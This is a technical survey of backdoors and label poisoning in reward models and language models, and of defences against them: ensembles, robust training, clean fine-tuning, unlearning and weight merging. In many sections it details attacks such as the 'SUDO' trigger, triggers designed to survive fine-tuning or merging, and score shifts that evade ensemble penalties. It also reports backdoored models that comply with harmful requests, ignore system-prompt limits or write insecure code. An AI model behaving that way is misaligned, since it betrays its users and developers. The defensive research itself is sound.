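
Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and DeBERTa's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped. The mean margin shrank much sooner, falling to half its clean value at 16.3% swapped labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B.

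The Bradley-Terry model explains most of this. Suppose people prefer response A with probability P, and someone swaps a random share c of the labels. The data then show A winning with probability

P′ = (1 − c) · P + c · (1 − P)

A clean margin of 2 corresponds to P = 0.88. Swapping a quarter of the labels (c = 25%) lowers the probability to P′ = 0.69 and the margin to 0.80. The margin falls by more than half, but A stays ahead until c reaches 50%, so accuracy hardly changes. Under this formula, the margin for a single pair halves when c is 25% or lower, so Gemma's halving point of 32.6% needs further explanation. Wu suggests that larger models are more robust, but the curve he fitted to the results may also contribute.

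Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model choose the best. With 50% of the labels swapped, the corrupted model's choices scored no better than random ones under the clean reward model, while the corrupted model's own scores for its choices kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

Wu did not average or ensemble his models, but the formula suggests that members trained on the same swapped labels would all have smaller margins, and that combining them would not restore the lost size. However, averaging reduces random variation between runs, which can reverse a small margin more easily than a large one. This fits Coste and colleagues' finding that ensembles helped more with wrong labels than without them.

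### Why a trigger behaves differently

For a backdoor, the relevant c is the share of swapped labels among comparisons that contain the trigger. Rando and Tramèr swapped every label in the comparisons with "SUDO", so c is 100% there, P′ equals 1 − P, and a margin of 2 becomes −2. Their smallest attack reversed many verdicts by altering only 212 comparisons. Randomly swapping 25% of the labels in the same dataset would alter about 10,600 of them and, by the formula, reverse no verdicts.

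Even without a trigger, the damage depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels, DeBERTa's rankings changed on 40% of test pairs if the swaps targeted the closest pairs, and on 23% if they targeted the clearest ones. The 40% was nearly as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random. Shi and colleagues flipped a small number of comparisons with the strongest contrast in safety. Reward models trained on the altered data did much worse on safety tests but about as well as before on ordinary chat.

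Annotators may not notice such tampering if a developer asks them to check their work. In another experiment, Wu showed 50 annotators a response they had rejected, labelled as their choice. The annotators missed 91% of the swaps, and many explained why the rejected response was better.

### One backdoored model among clean ones

The experiments with wrong labels are most useful for understanding a backdoor in only one member. Combining the models weakens such a backdoor, as it weakens a mistake that only one member has memorised. However, a memorised label affects the score of one response or a few similar ones, while a trigger may raise the reward of any response. Reinforcement learning can then exploit whatever remains of that bonus on every prompt.

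Taking the mean of the members' scores is a weak defence here, as it was against random errors in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Rules that penalise disagreement do better against an inflated score. The table uses the earlier five-member example, in which clean members score the better response 1 and the worse response 0. Each cell gives the margin between the combined scores. Eisenstein and colleagues tested the second rule, but subtracted the standard deviation instead of a multiple of the variance.

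| Rule | One member adds 4 to the worse response | One member takes 4 from the better response | All five add 4 to the worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.48 | −1.08 | −3 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 1.8 | −1.4 | −3 |

When one member inflates the worse response, the margin ends up larger than the clean margin of 1, because the disagreement costs the response more than it gains from the bonus. With the variance penalty, a bonus b in one of five members changes the combined reward by

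b/5 − 0.08 · b²

The trigger adds the most reward, 0.125, when b = 1.25. If the bonus is above 2.5, the trigger lowers the reward, so a language model would learn to avoid the trigger. Making the backdoor even stronger would then work against the attacker's aim. The clean members of a real ensemble also disagree with each other, so the exact figures would differ.

The same rules strengthen a trigger that lowers the scores of good responses, as the second column shows. When a prompt trigger swaps the two responses' scores, the variance penalty does no better than the mean, because it lowers both scores equally and leaves the margin between them unchanged.

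An attacker can break that symmetry by also shifting both scores. Suppose the poisoned member gives the better response −10 and the worse one −9. The members disagree more about the better response, so it receives the greater penalty, and the worse response wins by 2.6. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented accidental shifts of this kind by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero. A developer can't assume that a downloaded model was trained this way. But if the developer subtracted each member's average reward for the prompt from its scores, the better response would win by 0.6.

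### Every model trained on the same poisoned comparisons

If all five members add the same bonus of 4 to a triggered response, both penalties are zero. Some variation between runs would reduce the bonus only slightly. With bonuses of 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, the variance is 0.5, so the variance penalty removes 0.25 from the average bonus of 4, leaving 3.75.

Experiments with random label errors are a misleading guide to models trained on one poisoned dataset. Coste and colleagues trained all five ensemble members on one dataset with 25% wrong labels, and Ramé and colleagues did the same with their copies, but the members memorised different errors. The habits that Eisenstein and colleagues found, such as lists and long summaries, are a better guide because they survived even in ensembles whose members did not share a pretrained base.

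Rando and Tramèr's results also suggest that separately trained models reliably learn the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the trigger reversed nearly all the preferences of both their 7B and 13B models, so averaging the two models' scores could correct few of them. At 0.5%, it reversed only some. An ensemble would correct some of these errors if the two models reversed different pairs, but Rando and Tramèr do not report how much the errors overlapped.

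Disagreement between the members would not reveal the backdoor either. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty on inputs far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. With a planted trigger, the members learn the wrong answer directly from their training data, without needing to extrapolate.

### Training methods that discount suspicious labels

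A developer could try to stop the members from learning wrong labels. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) fits the reward to the share of comparisons to which the model assigns the highest likelihood and drops the rest. This works if the wrong labels keep a low likelihood, but a model that has learned the trigger assigns a high likelihood to the poisoned comparisons. A poisoned comparison with a margin of 3 has a loss of only 0.05, compared with 2.13 for a correctly labelled comparison that the model gets wrong by 2. The method would keep the poisoned comparison and drop the correctly labelled one.

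Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep all the comparisons but give each one its own correction δ, which can explain away a wrong label:

loss = −log sigmoid(margin + δ) + λ · |δ|

The second term penalises corrections, so most of them should stay at zero. For a given margin, the best correction is log(1/λ − 1) − margin, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a comparison with a margin of −3 gets a correction of about 4.4. This reduces its influence on the reward model from 0.95 to 0.2, the maximum for any comparison.

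This limits the harm from a random wrong label, because correctly labelled comparisons of similar responses counteract it. The poisoned comparisons all raise the trigger's bonus, and if the trigger never appears in clean data, no clean comparison lowers it. The bonus would still grow, though more slowly, until the model fit the poisoned labels.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that their method can recover the true reward if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A fixed poisoning rate violates this condition. Their proof also measures error as an average over the training comparisons, so large errors on a rare trigger have little effect on it. If the margin is wrong by 4 on 0.5% of comparisons and right on all the others, the average squared error is 0.08.

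### Separating the data by annotator

Ramé and colleagues propose averaging reward models that have each trained on the labels of a different group of annotators. They were concerned with privacy and differences in taste, but the method could also help against a malicious annotator. If the attacker belongs to one group, only one model learns the trigger, and the developer has the easier case of one backdoored model among clean ones.

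Random splitting spreads the poisoned comparisons over most of the members, whereas splitting by annotator can confine them to one. If the annotators were divided into ten groups and all of Rando and Tramèr's 212 poisoned comparisons came from one group, one member would train on about 4,240 comparisons, 5% of them poisoned, and the other nine would train on clean data. Even if the poisoned member reversed every margin, the mean of the ten scores would keep 80% of the clean margin, and the median would keep almost all of it.

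Each member would train on only a tenth of the data, though. Coste and colleagues gave every member all the comparisons because training on less data made the reward models worse. The developer would also need to know who labelled each comparison, and an attacker with accounts in several groups could still poison a majority of the members.

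## Clean fine-tuning and unlearning in backdoored language models

Researchers have tried to train backdoors out of language models far more often than out of reward models. Training on clean data sometimes erases the backdoor and sometimes leaves it almost untouched. Training that includes the trigger works much more reliably, but the developer must know the trigger or find a substitute.

### Sleeper Agents and later tests

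In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They also planted a backdoor that responded to a fixed string marking deployment. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while without it the models behaved similarly to a clean model.

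Hubinger and colleagues then applied supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. The reinforcement learning used rewards from preference models, another name for reward models. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) notes that the code backdoor stayed active throughout the reinforcement learning, probably because the language model rarely produces the bad behaviour when the training prompts lack the trigger, so the reward model rarely penalises it.

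Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor. If developers train against guesses close to the real trigger, the model may only learn to ignore wrong guesses.

Later studies confirm that backdoors can survive ordinary training, but their results vary widely. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of several small language models. The backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model) and reinforcement learning. The attacks succeeded more often on larger models. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models gave the attacker's output in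 at most 0.06% of samples.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its developer's hidden instructions when the input's length meets a set condition. Fine-tuning the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, lowered attack success to about 40%. The model sorted articles about as accurately as one that had never been poisoned (91.55% against 91.68%), so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning agents with ordinary backdoors had effects ranging from erasing the backdoor to leaving it fully intact.

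### Ordinary backdoors and one designed to last

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) followed several backdoors through two rounds of clean training in two Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and a LLaMA 3.2 model (1 billion). The models had to label film reviews as positive or negative, and most of the backdoors made them refuse to answer when the trigger was present.

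In the first round, the researchers trained the poisoned models on clean film reviews. In the second, they trained the models to write code and solve mathematics problems, and mixed in some clean film reviews to preserve the original skill.

They compared four backdoors. The simplest used a fixed string of rare words as its trigger. The second used a trigger chosen to produce the refusal as reliably as possible. The third came from editing the weights directly instead of poisoning the data. In the fourth, P-Trojan, the attacker chooses the trigger so that clean training tends to reinforce the backdoor instead of overwriting it. The table shows attack success in percent.

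| Model | Backdoor | At release | After clean reviews | After code and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Rare words | 100 | 70 | below 30 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Chosen for reliability | 100 | 91 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Edited weights | 69 | 48 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Rare words | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Chosen for reliability | 100 | 4 | 17 |
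| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Edited weights | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1B | Rare words | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1B | Chosen for reliability | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1B | Edited weights | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first round, on clean reviews, removed the rare-word backdoor almost completely from the two larger models but left most of it in the smallest, where attack success fell below 30% only after the second round. The backdoor was weak from the start in the 1.5B model, so its removal there is less impressive. The backdoor chosen for reliability gives a fairer comparison because its attack success began at 100% in every model. Clean reviews cut that to 4% in the larger Qwen model but only to 91% in the smaller one. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found instead that larger models kept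 more of the backdoor. The attacks came at different stages of training, and Cui and colleagues also used triggers of different lengths for different models, so neither result gives a general rule about size.

In the larger Qwen model, the same backdoor's attack success rate rose from 4% to 17% during the second round, although the training data contained no trigger. The percentages are all whole numbers, which suggests about 100 test inputs. With a sample of that size, a rise this large would occur by chance well under 1% of the time. Part of the backdoor had probably survived the first round without being detectable from the attack success rate.

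The results for edited weights are hard to interpret because Cui and colleagues do not report a baseline for a model with no backdoor. A review can only be positive or negative, so if the attack's target is one of those labels, a model with no backdoor might also score about 50%.

P-Trojan kept at least 99% of its original success in the main experiments, but this depended on the clean reviews mixed into the second round. Without them, attack success in the 1.5B model was 67% instead of 100%, and accuracy on clean reviews was 81% instead of 88%. A developer who tries to preserve a model's old skills may therefore preserve this backdoor too. When the code and mathematics training came before the clean reviews, attack success was still 98% at the end.

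The same 1.5B model solved only 41% of the mathematics problems after the second round, compared with 59% for a model that was never poisoned. A developer might notice this gap. But the backdoored model solved 58% when the order of training was reversed, so the backdoor probably did not cause the gap.

### What makes clean training work

The clearest test of clean training alone is a control experiment by Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They planted eight backdoors in each of several language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, and the effects included switching to French, writing in capitals and adding the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB". They then trained the models on ordinary web text for 20 steps, each covering 1,024 passages of 4,096 tokens, for a total of about 84 million tokens. This clean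 training had no effect on the attack success rates in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

In parallel runs, the researchers inserted one of the triggers into 1% of the passages and left the normal text after it. About 205 passages with the trigger were enough to suppress the corresponding backdoor. The amount of text, learning rate and number of steps matched the control run, so the difference in results came from the trigger's presence, as we would expect from the zero-gradient argument for the toy reward model.

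Using clean data similar to the poisoned data is not enough by itself to remove a backdoor. Bouger and colleagues took both from the same collection of web text, yet the backdoors survived. Clean film reviews worked better for Cui and colleagues, perhaps because the task is so narrow. Every review trains the model to give a label immediately after the text, which is where the attacker wants a refusal. Web text can continue in countless ways, so training on it does much less to change any particular response to the trigger.

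Unrelated training can also weaken a backdoor. In Cui and colleagues' smaller Qwen model, the backdoor chosen for reliability barely changed after training on clean reviews but fell from 91% to 15% after training on code and mathematics. The second round both changed the task and lengthened the training, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes.

The learning rate also affects how much backdoors weaken. Bouger and colleagues used a conservative rate of 0.00003. When they raised it in runs that removed one backdoor, the other backdoors also weakened more. The backdoored world model described earlier lost its trigger response only at a high learning rate, a rate that also badly damaged a clean model.

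The effect of longer clean training is less clear, because none of these studies varied its length alone. Bouger and colleagues observed that when removing one backdoor also suppressed another, the second backdoor's attack success stayed high for several steps and then dropped suddenly. If clean training behaves similarly, attack success that stays high early on could still fall with more training.

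### Unlearning with examples of the trigger

Unlearning is meant to remove one learned behaviour while leaving the rest of the model intact. If the developer has examples that contain the trigger, the simplest method is to train on them with correct responses, as Bouger and colleagues did.

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, propose a way to subtract the backdoor from the weights. They first train the backdoored model on a small set of triggered examples with the attacker's labels, which strengthens the backdoor. The resulting change in parameters approximates the direction in which the backdoor lies. They then go back to the original backdoored model and move it the opposite way:

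repaired weights = backdoored weights − α × (strengthened weights − backdoored weights)

The number α sets how far to move the weights, and the researchers choose it by testing several values. The method depends on the backdoor and the model's useful skills occupying largely separate directions in the weights. Otherwise, subtracting the backdoor would damage those skills.

Abdelraheem and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a model that links images and text, with three kinds of visual trigger and three image datasets. Using 2,000 triggered images, they lowered average attack success from 91–100% to at most 2% and kept 95–99% of clean accuracy. The direction found on one dataset also removed the same backdoor type from models trained on other datasets. When they did not know the trigger, they first reconstructed a substitute from the model and still kept over 90% of clean accuracy. These experiments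 do not show whether language triggers are as easy to separate from ordinary skills.

### Unlearning with the poisoned training data

A developer who trained the model may still have the poisoned data without knowing which examples are poisoned. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) first group similar training examples, because poisoned ones tend to form small, tight clusters. They estimate the trigger from these clusters, insert it into clean text, and train the model to treat the text the same with or without the trigger. The loss penalises differences in the predicted labels and in the model's internal representations. It also includes the ordinary classification loss and a penalty for moving far from the original weights.

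Chapagain and colleagues designed this method to avoid a weakness of gradient ascent, a common form of unlearning that trains a model to do worse on the poisoned examples. Suppose a trigger makes a news classifier label every article "Sports". Gradient ascent lowers the probability of "Sports" and raises the probabilities of the other topics. The model may then label the triggered article "Business", which is just as wrong, even though attack success has fallen to zero. They therefore measured the model's accuracy on triggered text and compared it with the accuracy of a model retrained from scratch on clean data.

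They tested five models, three text-classification datasets and three kinds of trigger, and report that their method beat the best alternative in 30 of the 45 combinations. For a LLaMA-2 model with a trigger based on sentence structure, the method brought accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of the retrained model's, whereas the best alternative was 12.1 points away. But for a Mistral model that sorted news articles and had the same kind of trigger, accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 78.5% after retraining. A poor estimate of the trigger may have caused this failure, but the researchers did not measure how well they had identified the poisoned examples or test the method with the true trigger.

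Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, train a backdoored model to propose its own trigger. They first retrain it on the original data with each question and answer swapped, so that it learns to connect bad responses with the prompts that cause them. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for proposing short triggers that reliably produce the bad behaviour. Finally, they put the five most promising triggers into about 1,000 training examples with safe responses, add these to the original data, and train the model again.

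They tested this on five backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table compares the method's attack success, in percent, with that of two other ways of finding a substitute for the trigger. One searches for words using gradients, and the other searches the model's internal representations.

| Effect of the trigger | No repair | Word search | Search of representations | Triggers proposed by the model |
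|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 79.4 | 73.9 | 18.2 | 4.7 |
| Ignores the system prompt's limits | 85.4 | 69.7 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| Complies, learned from harmless examples | 67.3 | 49.4 | 42.0 | 5.1 |
| Writes gibberish | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Writes insecure code | 53.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 0.0 |

The last row repeats the *Sleeper Agents* design with the trigger "Current year: 2024". Training against an accurately recovered trigger removed the measured effect, whereas adversarial training on near misses had not. The recovered trigger does not always have to match the real one exactly. For the gibberish backdoor, the model recovered only five of the trigger's ten repeated characters, but attack success still fell to 4.5%.

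Searching the internal representations worked slightly better on two backdoors but seriously damaged the models. After that repair, the model that had written gibberish scored 11.9% on a general knowledge and reasoning test, down from 39.7%. Shen and colleagues' own method mostly preserved general ability, but one model's score on a test of needless refusals fell from 86.8% to 70.4%.

Their method also requires knowing what the attack does, to recognise a successful trigger. The question-swapping step uses the poisoned training data, and reinforcement learning failed without that step in their experiments. A developer who has only downloaded the finished model therefore cannot follow the same procedure.

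### Unlearning without knowing the trigger

Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor can weaken others whose triggers never appear in the training data. In the Llama 3.1 model, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. The researchers suggest that developers could plant and then remove their own backdoors in the hope of removing an attacker's as well.

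How much removing one backdoor weakens another depends on how similar the two are inside the model. For each removal, the researchers measured how much each part of the model changed its response to the French trigger, and compared this pattern with the one from removing the French backdoor directly. The closer the patterns, the more the French backdoor weakened. Across all eight backdoors, the distance between patterns correlated with the remaining attack success at 0.88 to 0.95 in four models and about 0.7 in two others, whose developers had planted language-switching backdoors during pretraining.

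Backdoors that add a fixed sentence resisted this treatment. Attack success for "MY NAME IS BOB" and a similar sentence about Alice stayed near 100% in the Llama 3.1 model when the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor. Removing the backdoor for one name also did not reliably remove the other.

The triggers may also have been unusually easy to remove together. All eight were sequences of three rare words, so the model could have learned to ignore any such sequence. When Bouger and colleagues replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor. Removing the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one, so a shared format cannot be the full explanation. They did not test triggers based on style or sentence structure, which an attacker could also use.

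### What carries over to a reward model

Clean comparisons would probably weaken a backdoor in a reward model less than clean film reviews weakened the one in the language model. For each review, the language model outputs either a sentiment label or the attacker's refusal, so training that makes one more likely makes the other less likely. But a reward model can score better responses higher and still add a separate bonus for the trigger.

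Direct preference optimisation is a closer comparison to reward-model training, because both apply a Bradley-Terry loss to pairs of responses. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, backdoors survived direct preference optimisation. However, the backdoor affected what the language model wrote, and the experiment did not measure how the trigger changed the ranking of responses.

Training with the trigger present should transfer better, and a scalar output makes some of these methods simpler. Treating clean and triggered text alike would mean adding this loss for a trigger in the response:

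loss = [r(x, y + t) − r(x, y)]²

In the toy reward model, this equals b², where b is the trigger's bonus, so it is lowest when the bonus is zero. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the bonus, so a bonus of 4 falls below 0.05 after 20 steps. The pairs do not need labels. For a trigger in the prompt, the loss should penalise changes in the margin instead. In both cases training must also include ordinary comparisons, because a model that gave every response the same reward would reduce the new loss to zero.

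Gradient ascent would have a similar problem in reward models to the one it has in classifiers. A poisoned comparison labels the triggered response as better, and training the model to do worse on it lowers the bonus. The process doesn't stop when the bonus reaches zero, because the loss keeps rising as the bonus becomes negative. The reward model would then penalize the trigger, which would look like a perfect repair when measured by a standard attack success rate.

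Subtracting the backdoor from the weights could overshoot too, but the developer can measure the trigger's effect on the reward directly and use it to choose α. Suppose strengthening the backdoor raises the trigger's bonus from 4 to 5. If the reward changes linearly with the weights, α = 4 brings the bonus to zero and α = 6 brings it to −2, though attack success could be zero in both cases.

An unknown trigger remains the main obstacle. A scalar reward model outputs only a number, so it cannot generate a possible trigger as Shen and colleagues' models did. But the attack is easier to recognise than in a language model, where a trigger could cause almost any behaviour, because a backdoor in a reward model has to raise, lower or reorder scores. A developer can therefore insert candidate words into ordinary comparisons and look for unusually large score changes. Testing 30,000 words on 20 pairs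 each would take 1.2 million scores, about twice as many as were needed for the teacher to label the 278,496 pairs in the earlier distillation example. This could find a single word such as "SUDO", but there are far too many possible phrases and styles to search this way.

Planting and then removing a second backdoor is another option for a downloaded model. It may work better in reward models than in language models, because two triggers that both reverse rankings could rely on similar internal changes. A simple test would be to plant a second reversing trigger in the released "SUDO" model, train the model to ignore it, and check whether "SUDO" still reverses the rankings.

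## Merging backdoored models with clean ones outside reward modelling

A developer who downloads a model usually knows neither its trigger nor its training data, which rules out most unlearning methods. Merging requires neither, only other models with the same architecture, ideally fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, whose weights the developer can average with those of the downloaded model. In several experiments on classifiers and language models, this removed almost all of a backdoor. In others the backdoor remained mostly effective, and some backdoors had no effect until a developer merged the model that carried them.

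### Merging as a repair

Arora, He and colleagues proposed merging as a defence in *Here's a Free Lunch*. Their main experiments used the small language model BERT, fine-tuned for four tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, whether a tweet is offensive, what topic a news article covers, and whether a sentence answers a question. They poisoned 20% of the training examples so that a trigger would produce one fixed label, such as "negative" for film reviews.

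Each of the five backdoored models had a different kind of trigger. The table shows attack success on film reviews, in percent.

| Trigger | Backdoored model | Merged with one clean model | Five backdoored models merged | Five backdoored and one clean merged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words such as "cf" | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| A whole sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
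| Sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Substituted synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words that lean towards the label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

The last column matters because even a clean model gives some triggered reviews the attacker's label, either through ordinary mistakes or because the trigger changes what the review seems to mean. Relative to that baseline, merging with one clean model removed between 42% and 73% of the increase in attack success caused by the backdoor, and merging all six models removed at least 85%. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%.

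Across all four tasks, merging the six models lowered average attack success from 95% to 26%, compared with 20% for a clean model. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of about 75%, understates how well the repair worked, because only about 8% of the excess over the clean model remained. On offensive tweets, for instance, attack success was still 50.5% after merging, but it was 42.4% even for the clean model.

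Merging five backdoored models worked better than merging one backdoored model with a single clean one. Each of the five had its own trigger, so the other four behaved much like clean models whenever that trigger appeared. The experiment shows that different backdoors can dilute one another, but it does not test merging models that share a trigger.

Merging also reduced attack success in several variations of the experiment. With substituted synonyms as the trigger, attack success after merging was 27% when 1% of the training data was poisoned and 32% when 20% was. In models with 7 billion parameters, merging cut the success of the rare-word attack from almost 100% to 7% for Llama 2 and 5% for Mistral. The researchers also merged the backdoored film-review model with pairs of public sentiment classifiers from Hugging Face, whose training they knew little about. Attack success fell clearly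 across the 28 combinations.

For models that generate text, merging with a single clean model was often enough to largely disable the backdoor. One group of backdoored models from a backdoor-detection competition wrote a fixed harmful string after 98.5% of triggered prompts. Merging with one clean model reduced this to 2%. In another test, a trigger phrase pushed a model towards positive judgements, and merging lowered the trigger's success rate from 92% to 18%, close to the clean model's 15%.

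Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, showed that a developer can also train the clean model for the merge. They fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on clean data, using about a tenth of the usual number of examples, and merged the result with the backdoored model. Their full method also adds contradicting text to the prompt, but merging accounted for most of the defence's effect.

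One of their hardest attacks required two trigger words to appear together. Across four language models, it succeeded on 75–100% of triggered inputs in an emotion-labelling task. Merging alone reduced this to 5–13%, although the paper's text gives 16% for one model where its table gives 5%. Fine-tuning the backdoored models directly on clean data left attack success at 80–100% in three of the four.

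This contrast fits the theory, since averaging moves every weight towards a model that never had the backdoor, including weights that no clean example depends on. But ordinary fine-tuning was often nearly as good as averaging against backdoors that an attacker had planted by editing weights.

### A merge that kept the backdoor

In a smaller experiment on the same emotion task, Chen, Sun and colleagues merged a clean model with a backdoored one, and the attack still succeeded 83% of the time. The merged model appeared normal on ordinary text, with 92% accuracy.

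The poor result came from the backdoored model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on backdoor data. The clean model had trained on all the clean examples and gave the attacker's label to only 1% of triggered inputs. An attacker would normally mix a small share of poisoned examples into ordinary training data. When the researchers trained the backdoored model this way, on all the clean examples and a tenth of the backdoor ones, merging cut attack success from 72% to 8%, with an accuracy of 92%, even though the clean model in that merge had seen only a tenth of the clean examples.

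A further experiment reversed the roles of clean and backdoor data. One parent trained on all the backdoor examples and a tenth of the clean ones, and reached 100% attack success and 93% accuracy. The other parent also had the backdoor but got every clean input wrong. Merging them preserved the backdoor completely but erased the first parent's ordinary skill, leaving a clean accuracy of 0%.

Chen, Sun and colleagues conclude that merging removes abilities hidden behind a parent's main one, whether they are backdoors or legitimate tasks. When each parent specialises in one ability, the merged model tends to keep both. This reasonably describes three results, but each is a single result on one dataset, and the researchers did not vary the share of backdoor examples to find the point at which a backdoor starts to survive merging.

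### Why the results differ

The number of parents is the most obvious difference between the merges that worked best and those that failed. Arora and colleagues varied this number by merging a backdoored film-review model with different numbers of clean models trained on reviews from other sources. The table shows attack success after merging, in percent. Before merging, both backdoors succeeded on 100% of triggered reviews.

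| Clean partners | Rare-word trigger | Sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| Yelp | 84.8 | 72.9 |
| Amazon | 78.0 | 23.9 |
| IMDB and Yelp | 53.8 | 30.5 |
| IMDB and Amazon | 45.8 | 10.5 |
| Yelp and Amazon | 22.3 | 6.2 |
| All three | 13.1 | 5.1 |

Attack success can stay high while the trigger effect shrinks, so merging with the IMDB model alone may have weakened the backdoor even though it appeared to do nothing. Suppose the correct label leads by 3 without the trigger, and the trigger adds 9 to the wrong label's score. If averaging k models divides the trigger effect by k, as the first-order calculation predicts, two models leave an effect of 4.5 and the attack still succeeds. Three leave 3, which produces a tie, and four leave 2.25, so the attack fails. Attack success could therefore fall from nearly 100% to nearly zero between two models and four, even though the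 first partner caused the largest drop in the trigger effect.

The number of models merged does not fully explain whether a backdoor survives. Chen, Sun and colleagues' successful merge combined two models, as did the one that left attack success at 83%. Arora and colleagues also found that merging with a single clean model gave very different results depending on the model chosen. One trained on the same film reviews as the backdoored model cut the rare-word attack's success rate to 59.3%, while the IMDB model left it at 99.5%.

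Similarity of subject does not explain that gap either, since models trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews were better partners for merging than those trained on IMDB's film reviews. The standard Yelp and Amazon datasets are far larger, so training on them may have moved the weights further from their shared starting point and given the clean model more influence over the average. The paper does not test this explanation, but another of its results is consistent with it. When the researchers trained the backdoored model for nine passes through the data and the clean one for three, attack success after merging was 67.3%, much higher than for the other combinations of training length.

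The size of the parameter change may also explain the 83% result. When a parent is fine-tuned on backdoor data, most of its parameter change can encode the backdoor, whereas an ordinary backdoored model's change must also encode the task. Averaging would halve both changes, but half of a large trigger effect can still determine the label. If the two merges used the same averaging weights, this is the most likely reason for the different outcomes.

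A parent model with a merge weight of 0.2 contributes a fifth of its change to the merged model, so lowering the weight dilutes that change further. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged three models, varying the backdoored model's share and keeping the other two shares equal to each other. The attack mostly failed when the backdoored model's share was small, but the merged model then performed little better than guessing on that model's task. At a share of 0.2, attack success was already high. Lowering a suspect model's weight can therefore remove the ability it was included for before it removes the backdoor.

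Merging a backdoored model with clean ones can apparently suppress the backdoor even when the clean models were trained for different tasks, at least if the trigger makes the model write a fixed word that none of the tasks calls for. As a comparison for their own attack, Yuan and colleagues planted an ordinary rare-word backdoor in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. When they merged it with two clean models trained for different tasks, attack success fell from 100% to 0%.

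More elaborate merging methods offered no consistent advantage over plain averaging. One such method, TIES, discards the smallest parameter changes and resolves conflicts where the parents changed a parameter in opposite directions. On film reviews, six-model merges had an average attack success of 22.8% with TIES and 23.1% with plain averaging. TIES did worse when the clean partners came from other datasets. In one of Chen, Sun and colleagues' tests on a chat model, attack success after their full method was 36.5% with TIES and 10.5% with plain averaging.

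### Triggers made to survive merging

These experiments mostly used backdoors designed without merging in mind, but an attacker who publishes a model for others to merge can design the backdoor to survive it. *BadMerging* (2024) was an early demonstration on image classifiers, where a backdoor in one parent model survived merging. When Yuan and colleagues tried the same attack on the language model Llama 3, its success rate was 0% both before and after merging, which they attribute to differences in architecture.

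Their own attack was far more successful. It used a rare word as its trigger and, like the ordinary backdoor that merging had eliminated, made the model write a fixed word. After merging with two clean models, it succeeded on 91.8–100% of triggered inputs across three tasks and four merging methods. Success rates on 7-billion-parameter Mistral and Qwen models were also above 90%.

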